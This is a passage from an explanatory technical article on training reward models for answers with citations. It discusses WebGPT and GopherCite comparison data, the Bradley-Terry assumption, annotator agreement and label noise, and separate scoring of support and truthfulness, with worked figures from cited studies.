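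The Bradley-Terry loss alone doesn't guarantee a result like this. One likely reason for the result is that GopherCite's reward model was also trained, with an auxiliary loss, to predict whether each answer was plausible and supported, regardless of the other answer in the pair. The threshold selected for support and plausibility, not for truth.

### WebGPT's comparisons and the accuracy of reward models

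WebGPT's 21,548 comparisons covered ELI5 questions, along with 480 comparisons on trivia, school science and requests to fact-check an answer. Nakano and colleagues gathered most of the dataset without planning to train on it. They had collected many of the comparisons to evaluate different versions of WebGPT, and reused them for training to avoid wasting them. The answers therefore came from models of several sizes and training methods, although most came from the largest model.

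WebGPT trained its final reward models on about 16,000 of the comparisons. The public release contains 19,578, which is every comparison marked as suitable for reward modelling by the end of the project.

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the annotator's preferred answer higher. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. Nakano and colleagues found that accuracy rose about 1.8 percentage points each time they doubled the number of comparisons and about 0.4 points each time they doubled the number of parameters, though the second trend was noisier.

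Both gains are small for the labor or model size they require. Going from 16,000 to 32,000 comparisons would take annotators about 2,700 more hours. Increasing the reward model from the smallest size, 760 million parameters, to the largest, 175 billion, takes almost eight doublings and adds about 3 points in total. Collecting a little over three times as many comparisons would add roughly the same amount. Neither trend can continue forever, since annotators often disagree and no reward model can match all of them.

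Other developers have used the public comparisons to test reward models trained on different data. *UltraFeedback* (2023) tested its reward model, UltraRM, on WebGPT's comparisons and three other sets of human labels. Across these sets, UltraRM was more accurate than the other openly available reward models, but not than a much larger closed one from the developers of LLaMA 2. One version of UltraRM, trained on a single overall score for each answer, did noticeably worse than the other two versions on WebGPT's comparisons but about as well on the other three sets. Judging long answers with citations may therefore require something that those three sets don't test.

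Nakano and colleagues didn't split the public dataset into training and test comparisons. Accuracies from different projects are therefore hard to compare, since each developer may hold out different comparisons, and a model may have been trained on comparisons used to test it.

The source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them on the same general-purpose questions from *UltraFeedback*. An existing reward model provided the test labels. Accuracy was 74% and 75% after training on two datasets that emphasise safety, 78% after training on a third, and 82% after training on UltraFeedback's own training data.

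Pukdee and colleagues attribute these results to two properties of the data. One is the size of the score gaps between answers, since small errors in the scores are less likely to reverse a large gap. The other, which they call connectivity, is roughly how well the training comparisons cover the differences between answers that matter in the test. The two safety datasets had large gaps but low connectivity. Low connectivity may also have contributed to WebGPT's mistakes on TruthfulQA, since nearly all of its comparisons were for ELI5 questions.

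### Does the Bradley-Terry assumption hold?

Giving each answer one score is a strong assumption, because two comparisons then determine a third. If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, both score gaps are 1, so the gap between A and C has to be 2. The model then predicts that annotators prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

When annotators weigh several qualities, their preferences might form a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. Suppose 60% prefer A to B because A has better sources, 60% prefer B to C because B is more complete, and 60% prefer C to A because C is clearer. The best training can do is give all three answers the same score, which predicts 50% for each pair. The average loss is then 0.693, while a model that predicted 60% for each pair would reach 0.673. Developers could easily overlook such a small difference,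 even though the reward model has learned none of the three preferences.

Pukdee and colleagues proved that training generally produces this kind of compromise. When no set of scores can reproduce annotators' preferences, minimising the cross-entropy loss leads to the scores whose predictions come closest to them. "Closest" here means the smallest average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The average gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data, so the scores depend on which comparisons developers collected as well as on annotators' preferences.

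They checked this with artificial data. They created 16 items with known correct scores and generated preferences that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. They then altered the preferences so that no scores could fit them perfectly, but kept the best-fitting scores the same. They trained a small network on increasing numbers of comparisons from each set of preferences.

| Comparisons | Average error in predicted preference, assumption holds | Average error in predicted preference, assumption fails |
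|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 131,072 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

In both versions, the learned scores moved towards the same best-fitting scores as the data grew. But when the assumption failed, the predictions were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average after more than 130,000 comparisons. More data of the same kind can't remove this error. Its size depends on how Pukdee and colleagues altered the preferences, so it doesn't indicate how large the error would be with real annotators.

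They also found that the assumption holds if, for each question, the preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently, one from a pool of preferred answers and the other from a pool of rejected answers. An answer's score is then the log of how many times more common it is in the first pool than in the second. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail when someone creates the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, because the two are then not independent.

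GopherCite's automatically generated comparisons come close to this case when the two answers differ only in their quotation. This doesn't prove there is a problem, because preferences can fit the Bradley-Terry model even when the two answers in each pair are related, and a genuine quotation should beat random sentences under almost any scoring.

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous language models. They tested the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. The Bradley-Terry model is the version of this axiom for two options at a time.

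Economists and psychologists have long suspected that the axiom fails for near-copies. Suppose an answer A′ is identical to A except that one citation points to the wrong page. Nearly everyone will prefer A to A′. But when each is compared with a very different answer, C, annotators might choose A 55% of the time and A′ 54% of the time, because other differences matter more. From those two figures, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators prefer A to A′ only 51% of the time.

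Bakshi and colleagues looked for this pattern among related language models. Before using any votes, they labelled pairs of models as versions of the same model, different sizes from the same generation, other models from the same company, or unrelated. For each kind of pair, they then estimated how much larger the score gap would have to be to match the votes, compared with unrelated models.

| Pair of models | Multiplier on the score gap | 95% interval |
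|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

For example, the larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of their 7,797 direct contests that didn't end in a tie, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. The pattern held when Bakshi and colleagues changed the questions, the time period and the treatment of ties, though the first multiplier fell to 1.21 when they used Davidson's model and counted all ties. The effect was in the same direction in a newer, much smaller set of votes. Related models also tied more often, in 43% to 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. People seem either to find related models equal or to clearly prefer one.

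Correcting for it barely changed the order of the models on the leaderboard, and most of the improvement in predicting new votes came from modelling ties better.

It is less clear whether reward models have the same problem. Chatbot Arena gives each language model one score across all questions, while a reward model scores one answer to one question. Related language models may be good at the same questions, which could produce the pattern even if Luce's axiom held for each question separately.

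Bakshi and colleagues examined this by having four AI judges choose the best of three answers. They replaced one answer with a near-copy of another and measured whether the near-copy took votes mainly from the answer it copied, which the axiom rules out. When they pooled all the questions, the near-copy did, and the odds of the dissimilar answer beating the copied one rose by about 10%. When they compared choices within each question, the average effect was about 3%, with an interval that included zero, and the effect was clear for only two of the four judges.

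They also looked at the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released in 2020, which are much closer to a reward model's training data. When both summaries came from the same policy, the multiplier was 1.17, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone. If the effect is real, reward models underestimate the gaps between similar answers from one policy. Best-of-n would still choose the same answer, since widening the gaps doesn't change the answers' ranking, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps.

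## How often do annotators agree, and what does disagreement do to the reward model?

When two WebGPT annotators judged the same pair of answers, they agreed about 73% of the time, and an annotator and a researcher agreed about 74% of the time. Nakano and colleagues counted a neutral label against a non-neutral one as half an agreement, so an annotator who picked one of the two answers at random would have scored about 50%.

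This way of counting does not measure how often annotators contradicted each other. The missing 27% might consist entirely of opposite choices, or there might have been none, with one annotator calling a tie and the other picking a winner in 54% of cases.

### Why agreement figures are hard to compare

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course compare 720 pairs of chatbot answers, with two people judging each pair. They report agreement of 59% or 81%, depending on how they treat ties. Applying two other common rules for ties to their results gives figures in between.

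| Treatment of a tie against a preference | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Counts as disagreement | 59% |
| Counts as half | 70% |
| Left out, along with pairs that both people called a tie | about 72% |
| Counts as agreement | 81% |

The rule for handling ties matters more when ties are common. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that about 26% of labels in MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons, are ties. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,832 votes from researchers on cited answers to scientific questions, and only 11% were "tie" or "both bad".

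Reported agreement rates can differ widely. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts chose between long research reports, with at least three experts judging each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts assigned to each MultiPref pair gave the same label only half of the time.

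| Material compared | Agreement between annotators | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts (Stiennon and colleagues) | 72% | left out |
| WebGPT's cited answers | 73% | count as half |
| Chatbot answers, 2025 | 70% | count as half |
| Research reports, 2026 | 71% | not offered |
| Chatbot answers in MultiPref, experts only | 50% | count as a separate label |

The first four figures are close, but partly by luck, because agreement also depends on which pairs developers choose. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement ranged from about 65%, for their least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. Lv and colleagues deliberately made their task harder by removing reports with obvious faults and keeping the two best for each question.

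Many papers report Cohen's kappa instead, which is meant to correct for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

With no ties and each report equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50%, so the experts' 71.4% agreement gives a kappa of 0.43. When nearly all labels are the same, kappa can be close to zero even though annotators almost always agree. In one check in *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time, but chance agreement was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.01.

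Filtering can also inflate kappa. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for about 40,000 comparisons. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. However, they collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. If annotators had only two options, any five labels would include three identical ones, so this procedure would produce perfect agreement even from random labels. The actual scale had six options, so the inflation is less extreme. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated the same measure on unfiltered labels and got 0.39 for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the series, and 0.27 for MultiPref.

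### What could 73% mean?

Suppose every pair has a correct label, there are no ties, and each annotator independently gives the correct label with probability q. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73

which gives q ≈ 0.84. On the same assumptions, the 74% agreement between annotators and researchers implies that the researchers were right about 85% of the time, hardly more often than the annotators.

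The equation has a second solution, q ≈ 0.16, because annotators who were wrong 84% of the time would agree just as often. Choosing the first solution means assuming that annotators are better than chance, which is reasonable for most questions but not for some questions about popular myths.

Each of the assumptions is doubtful for cited answers:

- **Every pair has a correct label.** If one answer is better supported and the other is more complete, the correct label depends on which matters more.
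- **There are no ties.** The 73% includes half-credit for ties against preferences.
- **Accuracy is the same for every annotator and every pair.** The range of 65% to 85% for summaries suggests otherwise.
- **Errors are independent.** WebGPT's annotators read the same quotations and instructions, and they may have believed the same myths. Shared errors increase agreement without increasing accuracy.

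Summary comparisons by Stiennon and colleagues provide a partial test. Single annotators agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three annotators agreed with them 77% of the time. If everyone made independent errors at the same rate, the majority vote would raise agreement to 78%. If everyone instead agreed on 44% of pairs and chose at random on the other 56%, single annotators would still agree with the researchers 72% of the time, but a majority vote wouldn't raise that figure. The data fit independent errors much better, but the test can't detect errors that the annotators shared with the researchers.

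Which of these accounts is right affects how much developers can expect a reward model to improve. Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement between their experts as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on their labels. Their best model reached 65.7%, and they conclude that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. But they tested it against the experts' majority choice, which is more reliable than a single expert's. If the experts' errors are independent, a model that always chose correctly would match a majority of three about 92% of the time. The limit is 71.4% only if all of the disagreement comes from pairs on which the experts choose at random.

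### Why do annotators disagree?

Clearer instructions can remove some causes of disagreement but only hide others.

| Cause | Example | Would training or clearer instructions remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | An annotator overlooks that a quotation leaves out the main claim | Partly, along with regular checks |
| Missing expertise | An annotator who doesn't know chemistry misses an error about how salt melts ice | No, unless the training teaches the subject |
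| Vague instructions | Annotators don't know whether a familiar fact needs a citation | Yes |
| Different weights on support and completeness | One annotator prefers a short answer with full citations, another a fuller answer with one uncited claim | They can impose an order of priority, but annotators may still think it wrong |
| Real dispute about sources | Annotators disagree on whether a ministry is reliable about the effects of its own policy | They can tell annotators what to assume, but the dispute remains |

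In the last two rows, agreement rises because the instructions determine which choice annotators should make. The label then records the developers' priorities. Those priorities may be sensible, but higher agreement is not evidence that they are right.

Carelessness is probably not confined to a few bad annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistent each annotator's ratings were in the PluriHarms dataset. Most annotators were more consistent than random ratings would be, but inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate group of highly inconsistent annotators for developers to remove.

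Expertise also changes labels. Jha compared expert and crowdworker labels in MultiPref on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The two groups still chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs. In a small experiment in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reconsidered judgements that conflicted with an AI model's. They switched to the model's judgement more often on questions further from their specialty. The model's explanations may have corrected real mistakes, or people may be easier to persuade about subjects they know less well.

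Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement by examining 100 pairs on which annotators had clearly disagreed, 50 from each of two datasets. Disagreement on a single pair could have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

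The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects people's tastes rather than mistakes. This may be less true of answers with citations, because the study used general chatbot requests, including creative writing. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes of disagreement, with a kappa of nearly 0.6.

Instructions may reduce the influence of annotators' taste. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) were told to focus on substance, and only 5.9% of their written reasons mentioned style. However, people can be swayed by an answer's style without mentioning it.

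Agreement also varies by subject. In Lv and colleagues' comparisons, kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life, and 0.35 for the arts. On the same assumptions as before, the highest and lowest values correspond to about 75% and 67% agreement. People seem to agree more where facts are easier to check, but the difference is fairly small.

Discussion can settle many disagreements. When Stiennon and colleagues discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose from about 73% to about 95%, presumably partly because people noticed things they had missed and partly because they gave way.

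### Random errors shrink the score gaps

Suppose 90% of annotators would prefer answer A to answer B if they made no mistakes. The reward model should then learn a gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. If random mistakes flip 20% of the labels, the share of labels for A is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

and the learned gap falls to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

| True preference for A | Gap without errors | Observed preference with 20% flipped | Learned gap |
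|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

Label errors shrink large reward gaps most. With 20% of labels flipped, the gap between two answers' scores can't exceed 1.39, even if one answer is excellent and the other is nonsense. The better answer still scores higher as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, so with unlimited data best-of-n would choose the same answer. With limited data, errors make close pairs harder to rank, and at a 20% error rate it would take nearly three times as many labels to rank them as reliably. Reinforcement learning would also push the policy less strongly towards the better answer, because the gaps are smaller.

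Labeling errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across questions. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets ranges from very low to nearly 50%, and notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Suppose annotators make mistakes on 5% of everyday questions and 35% of technical ones. A true preference of 90% would then produce a reward gap of 1.82 on an everyday question but only 0.49 on a technical one. The training signal would be weakest on questions whose answers annotators find hardest to check, and readers may most need reliable answers to those same questions.

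### Divided annotators and unsure annotators

Random errors are different from firm disagreement, but a reward model can't always distinguish them. Imagine two groups of annotators comparing a short, fully cited answer with a longer one that has an uncited claim:

- In the first group, 60% always choose the short answer and 40% always choose the long one.
- In the second group, everyone is unsure, and each person chooses the short answer 60% of the time.

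In both cases, 60% of labels favour the short answer, so the learned reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Two different annotators agree 52% of the time in either group. Collecting more single labels for this pair wouldn't help, since the share would stay at 60%.

Asking the same people twice can distinguish the two groups. Everyone in the first group would repeat their choice, while people in the second would do so only 52% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Slight preferences were less stable than strong ones. WebGPT's reward model treated slight and strong preferences alike, so it lost some information about which labels annotators would have repeated.

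Dsouza and Kovatchev had each person both compare answers and rate them one at a time. A person's ratings implied the same choice as their own comparison 60% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as disagreement. Two different people making comparisons agreed 59% of the time, counted the same way. The change of format may explain some of the inconsistency within each person, but much of the apparent disagreement between people may come from individuals judging inconsistently. Agreement between people was about the same for ratings and comparisons, which is evidence against the idea that comparisons are more consistent.

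Choosing the short answer does little harm if everyone is unsure, but if the group is divided, best-of-n gives 40% of people the answer they firmly consider worse, every time. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that when annotators differ in ways developers can't observe, comparing two answers isn't enough and developers need preferences among three.

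### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, mood, or instructions. They prove that a reward model trained with the usual loss combines these contexts the same way as a voting rule called the Borda count.

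An answer's Borda count is the share of annotators who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. If annotators compare every pair equally often and the data is unlimited, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count. This ranking isn't always the one a majority would choose.

Suppose there are three answers to a question:

- X is thorough and clear but has an uncited claim.
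- Y is short and clear, with a citation for every claim.
- Z has the same content and citations as Y but is badly written.

Sixty percent of annotators prioritize completeness and clarity and rank the responses X, Y, Z, while the other 40% prioritize source support and rank them Y, Z, X.

| Answer | Share preferring it to each of the others | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% over Y, 60% over Z | 0.6 |
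| Y | 40% over X, 100% over Z | 0.7 |
| Z | 40% over X, 0% over Y | 0.2 |

Y comes first, even though 60% of annotators prefer X to Y. Y's fitted score is about 0.31 higher than X's, which predicts that 58% of annotators prefer Y. Without Z, X would have come first. Adding a badly written answer to the dataset can therefore change which of the two good answers a reward model favours.

Annotators may also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's Borda count would fall to 0.4 and X would win. Paid annotators probably have little reason to do this, but people with a stake in which sources a model relies on might.

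The Borda count also doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority badly need the information. The reward model learns to rank answers with this information lower, although including it would do more good on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. However, the ranking does usually match the average benefit when hidden context affects all answers in the same random way.

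### How well do the remedies work?

**Screening annotators** increases agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after the developers removed outlying labels and untrusted annotators, among other checks. But discarding labels that disagree is bound to increase agreement, so the rise doesn't show that the remaining labels were better. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering generally made their reward model less accurate, and that leaving out the annotators who agreed least with others didn't help either.

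Screening annotators for agreement with the researchers, as GopherCite's developers did, also selects for agreement with the researchers' mistakes. If those researchers were right 85% of the time, as the earlier calculation suggests WebGPT's were, a candidate who was always right would still have about a 35% chance of matching fewer than 17 of their 20 preferences.

Majority votes work well against random errors. In the example with 20% of labels flipped, taking the majority of three labels would raise the observed preference from 74% to 83% and the learned gap from 1.05 to 1.60, closer to the true 2.20. In the divided group, the same method would raise the gap from 0.41 to 0.61, making the majority look larger than it is. Developers need to know whether disagreement comes from random errors or a divided group before they use majority votes.

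**Keeping several labels per pair** avoids this exaggeration. If two out of three annotators prefer A, developers can train on a soft label of 0.67 instead of 1. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds such labels from four public datasets. Zhang and colleagues found that training on the majority choice gave slightly better accuracy than training on every label, at 66.3% against 64.8% on MultiPref and 68.3% against 67.8% on HelpSteer2. Training on every label made the reward model less confident in general, but no better at identifying pairs on which annotators disagreed.

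Collecting several labels per pair also means fewer pairs for the same amount of work. With three labels per pair, WebGPT would have had a third as many pairs. Based on the trend Nakano and colleagues measured, this would have lowered the reward model's accuracy by about 2.9 percentage points, before any gain from cleaner labels.

**Modelling individual annotators** requires knowing who gave each label, which an anonymous dataset doesn't record. Liu and colleagues describe a common version in which each annotator has a reliability β, and the probability of preferring A becomes σ(βd). When the gap d is 1, an annotator with a β of 2 prefers A 88% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 only 62%. A single β can't describe someone who is reliable about chemistry but not about law, so newer versions let β vary with the type of question.

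Developers usually have to estimate β, an annotator's reliability, from the labels, so it partly measures how often the annotator agrees with the others. An annotator who correctly rejects a myth that everyone else believes will look unreliable. Other models learn a separate set of preferences for each person or group. This makes sense for length or style, but not for factual questions such as whether carrots improve eyesight, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

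**Predicting a distribution of scores** is a way to identify answers that divide people. Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model gives each answer a mean score μ and a spread s, and the probability of preferring A is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They tested the idea on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. The share of variation in scores that the answers themselves explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the two combined. The method had detected that the combined labels were following different criteria.

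They then scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range, so that an answer rated badly on either criterion would score low. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A second version of their method reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A similar approach might favour cited answers that satisfy both the annotators who put support first and those who put completeness first, but this experiment didn't test that.

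The spread is hard to learn from single labels because a 60% preference could come from a small difference in means with a small spread, or from a large difference with a large spread. When Zhang and colleagues trained this kind of model on MultiPref, it correctly predicted annotators' choices only 53% of the time. Their own version, which also used the strength of each preference and all of the labels for each pair, was 66% accurate, the same as an ordinary reward model.

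They also measured how well each model separated pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their version scored 0.62 on MultiPref, compared with 0.46 for an ordinary reward model trained on majority labels, but it would still miss many of the pairs on which annotators disagree. Someone would also still have to read the answers to find out whether a large spread came from carelessness, a lack of expertise or a real dispute about the sources.

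## Should truthfulness and source support be scored separately or within one overall preference?

WebGPT's annotators rated the trustworthiness of sources and the support, relevance and coherence of the answers, in addition to giving a final rating. The other ratings could help explain why one answer beat another, but Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the final rating.

WebGPT also tested an auxiliary loss, which trains the network to predict a second rating alongside the overall score, such as which answer contains less unsupported information. The two outputs share most of the network's weights, so learning to predict support could also improve the overall score. The auxiliary loss didn't significantly improve accuracy on held-out comparisons.

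Nakano and colleagues don't name the ratings they tried or give any figures, so the possible reasons are guesses:

- **Too few ratings.** For most of the project, annotators had to give the other ratings in only 10% of comparisons. If they had skipped every optional one, the 16,000 training comparisons would include only about 1,600 full sets.
- **Overlap with the final rating.** Annotators had already taken support and coherence into account when they chose an answer, so the separate ratings may have added little.
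- **A gain too small to detect.** If two reward models disagree on 10% of 5,500 held-out comparisons, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. A gain of half a point could be chance, although on WebGPT's own trend it would be worth about 3,400 extra comparisons.
- **The wrong test.** Accuracy on overall preferences doesn't measure how well a reward model detects unsupported claims. The auxiliary loss could have improved that ability without improving accuracy much, if annotators often chose for other reasons.

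The last possibility matters most for cited answers. Nakano and colleagues still thought the approach was promising.

### GopherCite's auxiliary loss

Menick and colleagues had more suitable data because GopherCite's annotators judged the support and plausibility of both answers in every comparison. The reward model had to predict a single yes-or-no label for each answer, indicating whether the answer was both supported and plausible. The final loss was the average of the preference loss and the loss for this prediction.

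Suppose the reward model gives a 73.1% probability that annotators prefer A, and they do. The preference loss is 0.313. The model also gives A an 80% chance of being supported and plausible and B a 60% chance, but annotators judge that only A is. The auxiliary losses are −ln 0.8 = 0.223 for A and −ln 0.4 = 0.916 for B, which average 0.570. Averaging that with the preference loss gives a final loss of 0.441. Most of the auxiliary loss comes from B, so training should lower the model's 60% estimate for B even though the model ranked the pair correctly.

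However, the auxiliary prediction isn't part of the reward. Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest preference score, so judgements about support can affect the choice only through the shared weights. The combined label also doesn't show which test an answer failed. An off-topic answer with a perfect quotation gets the same label as a sensible answer with no evidence.

Menick and colleagues' main results don't isolate the effect of the auxiliary loss. Their ablation study varies the number of candidate answers and model size. They also used the reward model's accuracy on overall preferences, not on support, to decide when to stop training it.

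### Marking errors instead of choosing an answer

Annotators can also mark what is wrong with an answer and where. Wu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), using questions that a model had to answer from supplied Wikipedia passages. Annotators highlighted each span that contained an error and chose the type of error. They also marked any sentences in the passages with information the answer should have included, then wrote a corrected answer.

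The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of three error types. To measure agreement, they had two workers mark the same 300 answers. The workers rarely highlighted exactly the same words, so the researchers counted them as agreeing on a unit of text if both found an error in it or neither did.

| Error type | Unit | Agreement | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | 83% | 69.6% |
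| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9% |

Workers checked facts only against the passages, so "incorrect or unverifiable" measures support more than truth.

For comparison, the same group of workers gave ordinary pairwise preferences. They saw four answers to each question and judged all six pairs, with ties allowed. They were supposed to consider every error they could find but didn't have to mark any. Judging all six pairs took about six minutes, the same as marking up one answer.

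Wu and colleagues report that workers agreed more on each error type than on pairwise preferences, because the error types were more concrete. The percentages slightly overstate how reliable the labels were, since workers marked 75% of answers as incomplete. Two people who each gave that label to a random 75% of answers would agree 62.5% of the time, so 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.60. That is still higher than the kappa of 0.43 that Lv and colleagues found among experts comparing research reports, though the tasks were very different.

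The reward model trained on pairwise preferences was only 57.2% accurate. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall judgements of long answers are more ambiguous and subjective than judgements about one kind of error. The accuracy gap between this model and the models for single kinds of error may exaggerate that difference. The model for missing information also ranked pairs, but a program had created its labels by matching answers to the passage sentences that the corrected version drew on. Such labels are likely to be more consistent than people's choices. The model for factual errors could have scored about 68% by never predicting an error, because about that share of the sentences in its training data had none.

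Wu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train one policy with the three reward models and another with the pairwise one. The reward model for factual errors passed 74.9% of sentences from the original policy, 78.1% from the policy trained with the pairwise model and 81.6% from the policy trained with the three reward models. This measure favours the policy trained with the three models because the reward model for factual errors was one of them. But workers who marked errors in answers to 200 test questions also found the fewest factual errors in that policy's answers.

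The policy therefore learned something about support from pairwise labels, even though workers never marked factual errors in the pairs. But training on these labels also made it produce more irrelevant and repetitive text than the original policy.

Overall, workers preferred the policy trained on separate scores for 61 questions (30.5%) and the one trained on pairwise preferences for 49 (24.5%), and called the rest ties. This difference could easily be due to chance.

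The experiment also did not isolate the effect of separating errors by type. Two of the separate reward models located errors within the answer as well, while the pairwise reward model gave one score at the end. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a model to avoid toxic language, where toxicity was the only type of error. Scoring each sentence reduced the toxicity measure to 0.081, compared with 0.130 when they scored only the whole text. Some of the benefit in question answering may likewise come from locating errors rather than separating them by type.

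### Building pairs that differ on one principle

Developers can also separate support from other qualities by constructing pairs in which they already know why one answer should win. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, did this for several principles, including three that concern evidence or truth:

- **Groundedness:** ChatGPT's answer with relevant search results to draw on should beat its answer without them.
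- **Truthfulness:** an answer should beat a version of itself in which a language model has replaced its claims with false but believable ones.
- **Relevant grounding:** an answer written from relevant passages should beat one written only from irrelevant passages.

Other pairs covered usefulness (based on votes from the question site Stack Exchange), relevance and thoroughness. The researchers had people check each kind of pair and discarded the kinds where people preferred the intended winner less than 70% of the time.

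Rosset and colleagues trained a small reward model, with 220 million parameters, on growing combinations of these pairs. Unlike cross-entropy, their margin loss stops widening the gap between two scores once the gap reaches a set size. They then tested the models on pairs of answers to difficult research questions, with the majority choice of at least three annotators as the label.

| Training pairs | Agreement with annotators |
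|---|---|
| Usefulness | 38.3% |
| + relevance | 34.2% |
| + groundedness | 56.5% |
| + truthfulness and relevant grounding | 65.9% |
| + thoroughness | 66.8% |

GPT-4, which scored all the answers to a question together, agreed with annotators 65.4% of the time and scored the answers as tied in another 8.9% of cases. Adding the specially built pairs clearly helped, but the baseline was low because votes alone scored below chance.

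It is hard to make two answers differ in only one respect. In another test, the reward model received the search results and had to rank the answer that used them above the one that didn't. It succeeded 69.5% of the time after training on groundedness pairs, but only 22.8% of the time when Rosset and colleagues added the truthfulness pairs. One likely reason is that they made the false answers by altering answers that used search results, then ranked them below answers written without any search results. The reward model could then reduce its loss by giving low scores to anything that looked like a cited answer. Adding pairs with relevant and irrelevant passages raised the success rate to 73.7%.

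These reward models also did poorly on WebGPT's comparisons, which weren't in their training data. The small model trained on every principle was 58.1% accurate and the best larger model was 61.3% accurate, compared with 56.7% for always choosing the longer answer. A model can learn each principle from clear examples without learning how WebGPT's annotators balanced them.

Rosset and colleagues combine all of the principles into one score, which they list as a limitation. A low score doesn't show whether an answer is false, poorly grounded or just incomplete. The mix of training pairs also implicitly weights the principles, since adding more pairs of one kind gives that principle more influence. They didn't use the scores to train a policy, so it is unknown whether doing so would have made answers better supported.

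### Several scores from one network

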